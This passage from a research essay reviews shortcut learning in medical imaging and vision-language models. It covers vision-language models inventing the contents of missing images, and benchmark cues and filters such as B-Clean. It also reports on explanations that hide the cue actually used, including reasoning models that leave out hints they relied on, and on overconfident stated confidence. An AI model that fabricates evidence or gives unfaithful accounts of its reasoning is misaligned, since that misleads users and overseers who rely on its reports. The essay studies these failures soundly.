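Shortcuts in medical images can be harder to notice because people do not write the cues into the images. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. A convolutional network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

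Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH. As a result, a rule that ranked X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at the image, reached an AUC of 0.861. AUC measures how often an X-ray with pneumonia ranks above one without, counting ties as half. In about 73% of such pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. Another 25% or so are from the same hospital and tie, which gives an AUC of roughly 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. The rule is useless within a single hospital, and the trained network also did much worse there than on the combined X-rays, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

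Hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the hospitals' pneumonia rates. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
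| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. The balanced set had the lowest score on familiar hospitals and the highest in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the rise in the middle column is much larger than chance would explain.

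A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have been enough, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each sufficient to identify the source. The problem remains even when a model is tested and used in a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network could tell the two departments apart every time, and their pneumonia rates differed (41.1% and 32.8%).

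Two years later, developers of COVID-19 detectors often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system. Their positive images came from an online collection, largely of figures from scientific papers, and their negative images came from the NIH, so any systematic difference between the sources perfectly predicted the disease label. On X-rays from other hospitals, the models lost half their predictive performance. The gap remained when both kinds of image came from a single region of Spain.

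To find out which cues mattered, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. This raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost all had a smaller effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually were in the positive images, also raised the model's predicted odds of COVID-19.

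Some of the remaining half of the performance may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If infection rates differ between men and women at both the original and new hospitals, a model could score well at the new one without detecting the disease. They infer that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they showed that these shortcuts were available without measuring how much each contributed.

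*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later searched four COVID-19 datasets for two cues, image sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, and neither in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. Medical expertise may help, although a dataset without these two cues can still contain others. A review a year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as one major reason.

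### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would trust a model that relied on a shortcut, which none of the studies above did. They deliberately built a bad classifier, training it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

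The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier had labelled eight correctly, but had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.

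The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method Ribeiro and colleagues developed. LIME greys out different patches of an image, records how the classifier's output changes, and highlights the patches that contribute most to the answer. For the misclassified husky, it highlighted the snow. The students answered the questions again, and three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

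| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than a third of these trained students trusted a classifier that essentially detected snow, even though they had seen both of its telltale errors. Fewer than half suggested snow as a cue, and those who did also speculated about other patterns. People without that training, or who saw only the eight correct answers, would probably have done worse, but the study did not test this.

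The fall in trust is harder to interpret. The study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and repeating the questions may have hinted that something was wrong. Trust also did not depend entirely on spotting the cue. Only two students failed to mention snow the second time, so at least one of the three who still trusted the classifier must have mentioned it. The students only said whether they trusted the classifier, so the study did not test whether they would have relied on its answers.

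*LIMEtree* (2020) later questioned LIME's explanation of the husky photograph. Replacing a patch of snow with its average colour gives an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so this is a poor test of whether snow matters. The criticism is a good reason for caution when LIME is the only evidence for a cue. It weakens the wolf study much less, because Ribeiro and colleagues had built the snow cue into the training photographs and confirmed its effect on 60 other photographs.

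### When a cue is legitimate evidence

Much of this is arguably good use of evidence. Cows usually do stand on grass, and people also recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings. A doctor who knows that pneumonia is common on a ward should suspect it sooner there. Geirhos and colleagues accept that many cues reflect natural relationships and that what counts as the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Gururangan and colleagues likewise point out that the cues they identify do not make any example wrong. A dog is an animal, so a model that associates "animal" with entailment has learned something true.

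Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the mix of examples. If nearly every hypothesis with "no" in it is a contradiction, a model can score well without learning when the word does not signal one. Deleting the easy examples can create a new cue, because "no" would then appear mostly in the other two classes. They therefore suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead of trying to remove them.

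Whether a cue is useful also depends on what the user already knows. A doctor at Mount Sinai knows which hospital the X-ray comes from, so a model adds nothing to the diagnosis by recognising it. The doctor needs help telling one Mount Sinai patient from another, and on that task the AUC was 0.805, not 0.931. The cue was also unsound evidence about patients, because part of the difference in pneumonia rates may have come from the labels. Zech and colleagues had counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other datasets used.

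Some cues predict a disease at every hospital but don't help doctors diagnose it. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A drain is strong evidence of pneumothorax at any hospital, so a model that relies on drains could pass a test on X-rays from a hospital it wasn't trained on. But a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis, and the model would miss the patients who need it, those with a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed yet.

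## Whether current models still rely on shortcuts

Each network in the X-ray and sentence-pair studies learned one task from one dataset. Current vision-language models, which accept both images and text, train on much of the web. Like the older networks, they can rely on cues in a test. They also learn from training what pictures of a given kind usually show, so they can often answer a question about an image without using the image.

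### Describing images that are not there

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, on subjects from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to models with no image attached. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and called a response that did neither a mirage. Leading models at the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

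The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each cited structures that would identify that tissue. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. It named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it called the image normal.

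The rate depended heavily on the prompt. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised it to 90–100% for most models. In ordinary chat windows, models noticed the missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed most of that advantage. Software that loses a file might still add that line, though a person who forgets to attach a photograph normally wouldn't.

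Later models do better on at least some questions. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about missing medical images, giving them only the patient's age, sex and race. The models declined in 82% of roughly 11,700 responses and invented a diagnosis in 18%, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). These questions differ too much from those of Asadi and colleagues for a comparison of the two rates to measure progress. The responses were also brittle. When a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma nearly every time, but the effect disappeared when Vohra changed the phrase to "skin lesion". GPT-5.4 still invented diagnoses after the change.

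Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to the way developers train the models. Training lowers a loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image, and let $H$ stand for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best model that ignores images then has a higher loss than the best model overall by

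$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}}=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

This difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the wording of a yes/no question makes "yes" 90% likely and the image determines the answer. Ignoring the image then raises the loss by 0.47 bits. The increase would be 1 bit if the wording gave no clue to the answer, and zero if the wording alone determined it.

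Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a model for answering without evidence. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on black images and on images that did not match the question. According to an automated judge, the models answered as if the image supported the question in 45–88% of cases. Comparison with human labels suggests that the judge overcounted, so the true rates are probably lower.

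They then retrained one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different mixtures of examples. The mirage rate rose from 45% to 96% when every training question came with its correct image, but fell to 6% when they added black images and wrong images with "I can't answer" as the target response. This supports their explanation, because the rate depended on whether training included questions without the right image. However, the model trained with these added images also declined 22% of the questions that had the right image, up from 2%.

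### How much of a score survives without images

A model that describes images it was never given may still use real ones. Asadi and colleagues tested how much benchmark scores depend on images by running four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, using the same prompts. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

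These percentages overstate what the models got from the text, because they include lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. If a model scored 70% on it with images, random guessing would score about 50%, which is 71% of the model's score.

The table shows results for three of the models on the benchmarks MMMU-Pro (university subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). The scores without images are calculated from the counts of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report. The last column gives scores on the questions that remained after a filter called B-Clean, explained below.

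| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
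| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its score without images. Random guessing among five options would get 20% right. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the share it kept to 52%, which is still large for a test of image understanding.

Asadi and colleagues write that, for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. This is not true of Gemini 3 Pro in their own results. It scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them, and on MicroVQA it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the three models, therefore relied on images the most, although it could still get much of its total score from text alone.

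Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists was uneven because they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. But a model that never sees an X-ray can top this benchmark, so a top score on it is not evidence that a model can read X-rays.

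### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for flawed questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image silently. In the guessing condition, they told GPT-5.1 in its instructions that the image had been removed and asked it to write down its best guess and its reason. Accuracy was lower than with silent removal on all three benchmarks in the table. Among the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, silent removal gave the higher score in 23 and guessing in 5, with 2 ties.

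A blind test that tells a model the image is missing and asks it to guess can miss questions that the same model answers correctly when nobody mentions the missing image. Benchmark auditors therefore have a good reason to remove images without telling the model.

Asadi and colleagues go further and propose that the model has two modes of operation. They suggest that when it acts as if an image were present, it can use hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when it treats the task as guessing. The experiment cannot establish this. In the added note, the researchers told the model that the image was missing, asked for a guess "based on your knowledge" and requested a reason, and any of these changes might have lowered the score. A better test would be to tell the model that the image is missing and change nothing else. Even that test would compare two situations without an image,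 and the model might work differently when it has one.

Other work confirms that wording alone can greatly change a model's behaviour. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) paired ordinary photographs with questions that the photographs could not settle. Three commercial models declined to answer only 16.3% of the time on average when asked the question directly, but correctly said it was unanswerable 94.9% of the time when asked whether it could be answered. The second wording also made them too strict, and they accepted only 68.4% of the answerable questions, down from 98.0%. The drop under the guessing instruction may partly reflect a similar shift towards caution.

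In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a model producing a mirage sometimes answers from the text alone and sometimes builds an internal representation of an image that does not exist. They base this on finding that a simple classifier could detect mirages from the internal activity of two open-weight models more easily on some benchmarks than on others. They leave the causal test to later work. If they are right, removing cues from a benchmark's text would solve only part of the problem.

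### Filtering out the questions models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a filter for existing benchmarks. It runs every model under comparison without images, removes each question that any of them got right, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With the three models in the table, this left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

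B-Clean also deletes questions that a model answers correctly by chance, so the removal of about three quarters of the questions does not mean that three quarters contained cues. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions ($1-0.8^3$), and B-Clean would delete all of those. Comparing more models increases the number of sound questions the filter discards.

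The filter also changes the kind of question that remains. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. One explanation is that B-Clean keeps the questions whose wording led every model to a wrong answer, much as the "hard" sentence pairs in the earlier studies were those that a blind classifier had got wrong. A model that gives some weight to the text would do worse than chance on such questions. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures and recommend using them only to compare the models that went through the filter.

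Filtering changed how the models compared only slightly. Gemini 3 Pro came first throughout, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on two of the three benchmarks, with gaps of two points or less after filtering.

### Training a blind model on the test set

An ordinary blind test can miss patterns that a model would learn if it trained on similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, look for such patterns before a benchmark is released. Their method works as follows:

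1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the text of four parts, including the correct answers but no images.
3. Score it on the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat with each part held back in turn, so that every question gets a score.
5. Subtract the score that the same model had before training.

The last step separates two kinds of shortcut. One is knowledge a model may have from its general training, such as how tall refrigerators are, which raises its score before the procedure starts. The other is regularities in the test itself, which produce the gain from training. For example, more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark about the layout of rooms in videos, have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, which includes questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that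 mention them.

Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model. The table includes MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had already tried to exclude questions that models could answer without seeing the image.

| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
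| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, which partly explains why a model can learn so much from their text. MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, consists of university-level questions and showed no gain on this measure. Yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from general knowledge. The exact gains in the table are uncertain. Counting only the model's top choice changes the MMMU result from −0.7 to +5.4, and repeated runs on CV-Bench gave gains of 13 to 18 points.

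Models can learn these patterns without access to the test. Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who saw only the score with video might have reported a large advance in spatial reasoning.

To reduce the bias, Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each type of question and removed 54% of VSI-Bench. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. This suggests the filters targeted questions that the model could answer without video. But the gap grew by this much in only two of the seven models tested, and Brown and colleagues did not repeat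 their five-step procedure on the filtered set, where new patterns may have appeared.

### Cues in medical exam questions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined six sets of medical multiple-choice questions with images. They gave 13 configurations of open-weight models different parts of each question:

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
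| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

The models kept 86% of their accuracy without the image, but not all of that comes from shortcuts. Exam questions often describe the patient's history and symptoms, which a doctor would also use. The 54% is a problem for someone who uses the full score to measure how well a model reads images, but less so for someone who wants to know how often the model reaches the right diagnosis from the whole case.

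Some cues have no medical meaning. For example, exam writers tend to make the correct option longer and more precise than the others. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the options of 306 such questions so that the correct one no longer stood out, and the models' accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Removing words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options lowered it by 3.5 points. After the length edits, the models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. That pattern is consistent with the models having avoided short options before the edits. But the longer wrong options may simply have been more plausible, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out.

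They then assembled MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 filtered and repaired questions. Accuracy fell to 5.2% without images, but was only 26.6% with the full input. As with B-Clean, accuracy far below chance without images suggests that the selection favoured questions with misleading text. Weak vision does not fully explain the low accuracy with the full input, because Wang and colleagues attributed 29 of the 70 errors they classified from a development set to faults in the questions or data.

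### Damaged text, images and sound

If a model gets its answer from one convenient cue, damaging that cue should make it perform much worse. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modality Fault Lines* on 14 "omni-modal" models, which accept text, images or video, and sound. They damaged one input at a time in 273 questions, for example by deleting words, adding visual noise or muting part of the audio. Reviewers checked that the damaged images and recordings were still intelligible.

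Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on average across all 14 kinds of damage at the heaviest setting. Blurred and low-resolution images made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on undamaged inputs, fell from 84.2% to 72.6% when words were missing and to 73.6% when the image was noisy. Noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for the six commercial models and 11.3 for the eight open ones, so higher accuracy on clean inputs did not bring more resistance to noise.

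Some of this loss is not brittleness, because a text with many words missing contains less evidence, and people would presumably do worse on it too. But missing evidence does not easily explain why all 14 models did worse with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text when the image was very noisy. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on the remaining visual evidence when the text is obviously broken, but their tests do not identify the cause.

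Damaging the inputs in this way also cannot show that a model was using a shortcut, because a model that properly combined the text, image and sound could lose accuracy when any of them got worse. The tests do show that a score on clean inputs is a poor guide to performance on a noisy phone recording or a badly scanned page.

### Explanations that hide the shortcut

A written explanation could expose a shortcut, for example by stating that the model picked the longest option. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images, the models often did not mention such clues and instead described an image that would justify their answer. Even when the answer was right, these descriptions were not noticeably different from those the models wrote when they had the image. The small text-only model that topped the chest X-ray benchmark had never processed an X-ray, yet some of its explanations were indistinguishable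 from the reference explanations.

The same thing can happen when a model does receive an image. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers covered the lesion in 200 photographs of skin. The model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and tended to support it with a generic description of the disease. A reader who hadn't seen the photograph would have no reason to suspect that the lesion was covered.

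Newer models can classify images accurately and still explain their answers poorly. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were better than young adults at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. The wording of the question "Is this portrait real?" doesn't give the answer away, so the models must have used the images. But the visual details they cited matched their verdicts even when the verdicts were wrong. When a model mistook a real photograph for an AI-generated one, it still cited signs of artificiality.

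Language models can also use a cue in the prompt without mentioning it in their stated reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. They selected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The model had evidently used the hint in these cases, so an honest account of its reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones.

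Models also make the opposite error, mentioning a cue that they did not need. Wang and colleagues erased arrows, circles and other markings from 200 medical images. Some models had often cited these markings in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them. To find out whether an answer depended on a cue, researchers therefore have to change the cue and see whether the answer changes.

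Some explanations do reveal the problem. In one response that Vohra collected, the model wrote that it suspected sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, because of "demographics and classic pattern". In others, the model wrote that there was no image but still named a disease in a separate diagnosis field. A person reading the text would see that warning, but a hospital program that read only the diagnosis field would miss it.

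### Proofs that a program can check

The strongest counterargument comes from mathematics, where AI models in 2026 proved theorems that had been open for decades. Proof checkers such as Lean verified some of the proofs. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already proved, so they reject a fluent argument with a gap in it. An open problem has no answer key for a model to have memorised, and writing a proof involves no multiple-choice options, so a model can't succeed by picking the longest one.

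These results rule out the view that current models have only shortcuts. How the model found the proof also doesn't matter to the user. The proof would be just as valid if the model had tried thousands of bad ideas or was guided by superficial similarities between problems. A proof checker examines the very answer that the user wants to rely on, whereas a benchmark score is an average over old questions, and the user has to assume that the next question resembles them.

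The guarantee covers only what the checker examines. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, and the checker does not test the model's plain-language summary of the proof. Tests give a weaker guarantee for software, because a program may pass them all by handling only the tested cases, which is a shortcut in the original sense. Tests that cover more situations leave less room for such shortcuts.

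There is usually no comparable way to check an answer about an X-ray, a legal question or a forecast when it is given. We can't tell from a model's skill in mathematics whether it used the X-ray. The newest models in the blind tests described here are ones such as GPT-5.5, so we also don't know how often the strongest models of late 2026 invent the contents of a missing image. Researchers could measure this by repeating the same questions with the right image, a wrong image and no image.

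## Whether models know when they may be wrong, and why they do not say so

Users usually can't tell whether a model got its answer from the X-ray or from the wording of the question. A reliable confidence figure would still help them, because they could check only the doubtful answers. That a model "knows" it may be wrong means only that some number it computes or writes tends to be lower for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

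### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues measured a model's internal confidence in two ways, by the probability it gave its answer token and by the probability it gave "true" when judging its own answer.

Researchers, like any user, can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. Some models may not give a number at all. Under one wording of the task, Karmakar and Chatterjee got a readable figure from Mistral-7B in fewer than 5% of responses on three of their five tests.

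Different ways of asking a model for its confidence can give different results for the same answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash got 91% right, and the confidence percentages it gave with its answers were well calibrated (expected calibration error of 0.029). When the researchers asked in a second message how likely the same answers were to be true, its average confidence fell to 78%.

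### What post-training does to calibration

Overconfidence in AI models predates chatbots. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that the confidence of image classifiers of the time exceeded their accuracy. A simple fix, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose the constant using held-out data. A constant above 1 makes the predictions less extreme without changing which answer ranks first.

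In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could partly assess their own limits. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that the larger models in that study were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions and could evaluate their own answers.

In 2023, OpenAI published two calibration charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts compare the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options A to D with how often those options were right. The pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, was well calibrated. The model was clearly less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards some answers over others.

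Kalai and colleagues explain why prediction leads to calibration. If a model's probabilities for a group of answers are too high, scaling them down lowers its training loss, so training tends to remove the excess. Rewards do not have this effect. Take a set of questions that a model cannot tell apart, of which 60% have the answer A and 40% have the answer B (invented numbers). If the model gives A the probability $q$, its average loss is

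$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

This is smallest at $q=0.6$, where it is 0.67. At $q=0.99$ it is 1.85. Now suppose that each right answer earns one point instead. A model that picks A with probability $q$ earns on average

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

Picking A 60% of the time earns 0.52 points on average, and always picking A earns 0.60. Rewards therefore push $q$ towards 1, although the model has learned nothing new about the questions.

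*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the change by comparing released versions of six open-weight models from before and after post-training. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and read confidence from the token probabilities. The table gives the ECE of the larger model from each of the three families. The last column adds the chat format, the user and assistant turns in which people normally use these models.

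| Model | Before post-training | After, without chat format | After, with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Across all six models, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. The chat format added another 0.027 to ECE. The post-trained models were therefore right slightly more often, but the probabilities they gave their answers matched how often those answers were correct much less closely.

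### More confidence in the model's "own" answers

Models also tend to show more confidence in an answer when the chat format marks it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took each of the four options to a question, placed it in either the model's earlier reply or the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was in that option. When the option appeared in the model's reply, confidence was higher by an average of 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models, and on percentages it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

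This suggests a simple fix, which is to present the model's answer as the user's own before asking the model for a confidence figure. In the experiment, that improved calibration without retraining. But three of the four options for each question are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in all answers will look like an improvement on this test. The lower figures may not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

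### Too sure on hard questions, too modest on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, asking them to state their confidence as a percentage. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

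The cleanest evidence comes from a test Michael and colleagues designed, which gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess the age at which that person will die. The model also states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers can vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question.

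| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the hardest and the easiest version, the actual probability rose by 82 points and the stated confidence by only 46. Any source whose confidence changes too little with difficulty will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. The overall gap of nine points therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a harder set would have produced a larger gap. Karmakar and Chatterjee's five small models got only 16% to 29% of questions right on the hard exam MMLU-Pro, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

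Models that write out their reasoning did much better on the life-expectancy test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, against 0.48 for ordinary chat models. They also gave more precise figures. People tend to answer in multiples of five, and the chat models did so 91% of the time, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. The two groups also differed in size and training, so the written reasoning may not be the cause.

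### When stated confidence carries no information

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested Apple's on-device language model, which app developers can use. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.70, which puts its accuracy near 29%. The AUC was 0.47, so a wrong answer was about as likely as a right one to have the higher confidence. Three open models of similar size had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52, so the problem was not specific to Apple's model.

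The Apple model's uncertainty did show in its answers, which varied when Pandey and colleagues repeated a question. Comparing five answers to the same question distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics. The model's stated confidence had AUCs of only 0.53 and 0.52 on the same questions.

Meyer and colleagues found the reverse for larger and newer models. Comparing repeated answers gave an AUC of 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5, close to the figures for the Apple model, but the confidence percentages the two models stated reached 0.96 and 0.94. The studies therefore differed in whether the model's stated confidence was informative. Comparing repeated answers also misses errors that a model makes consistently. DeepSeek Flash gave the same wrong answer every time on four of the nine questions it got wrong.

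An AUC above 0.9 is hard to reconcile with the strong claim in the theory of epistemia that a model's expression of doubt reflects nothing inside it. The models may only have learned which kinds of question tend to be hard, without examining their own computation, but their expressions of doubt would still be useful to users.

These results still come from 99 trivia questions and only 17 errors between two models. The figures also depended on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in two other ways, 4–9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold, so someone who checked only the answers below 80% would have checked a somewhat different set with each wording.

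Grading errors can also make a model look overconfident, because the grader records a confident error when it rejects a correct answer that the model was sure of. Automatic grading put the two models' accuracy at 86% and 88%, and correcting the grades by hand raised these figures to 91% and 92%. The automatic grader had rejected "Hazell", for example, where the answer key listed "James Hazell".

### The frontier models of 2026

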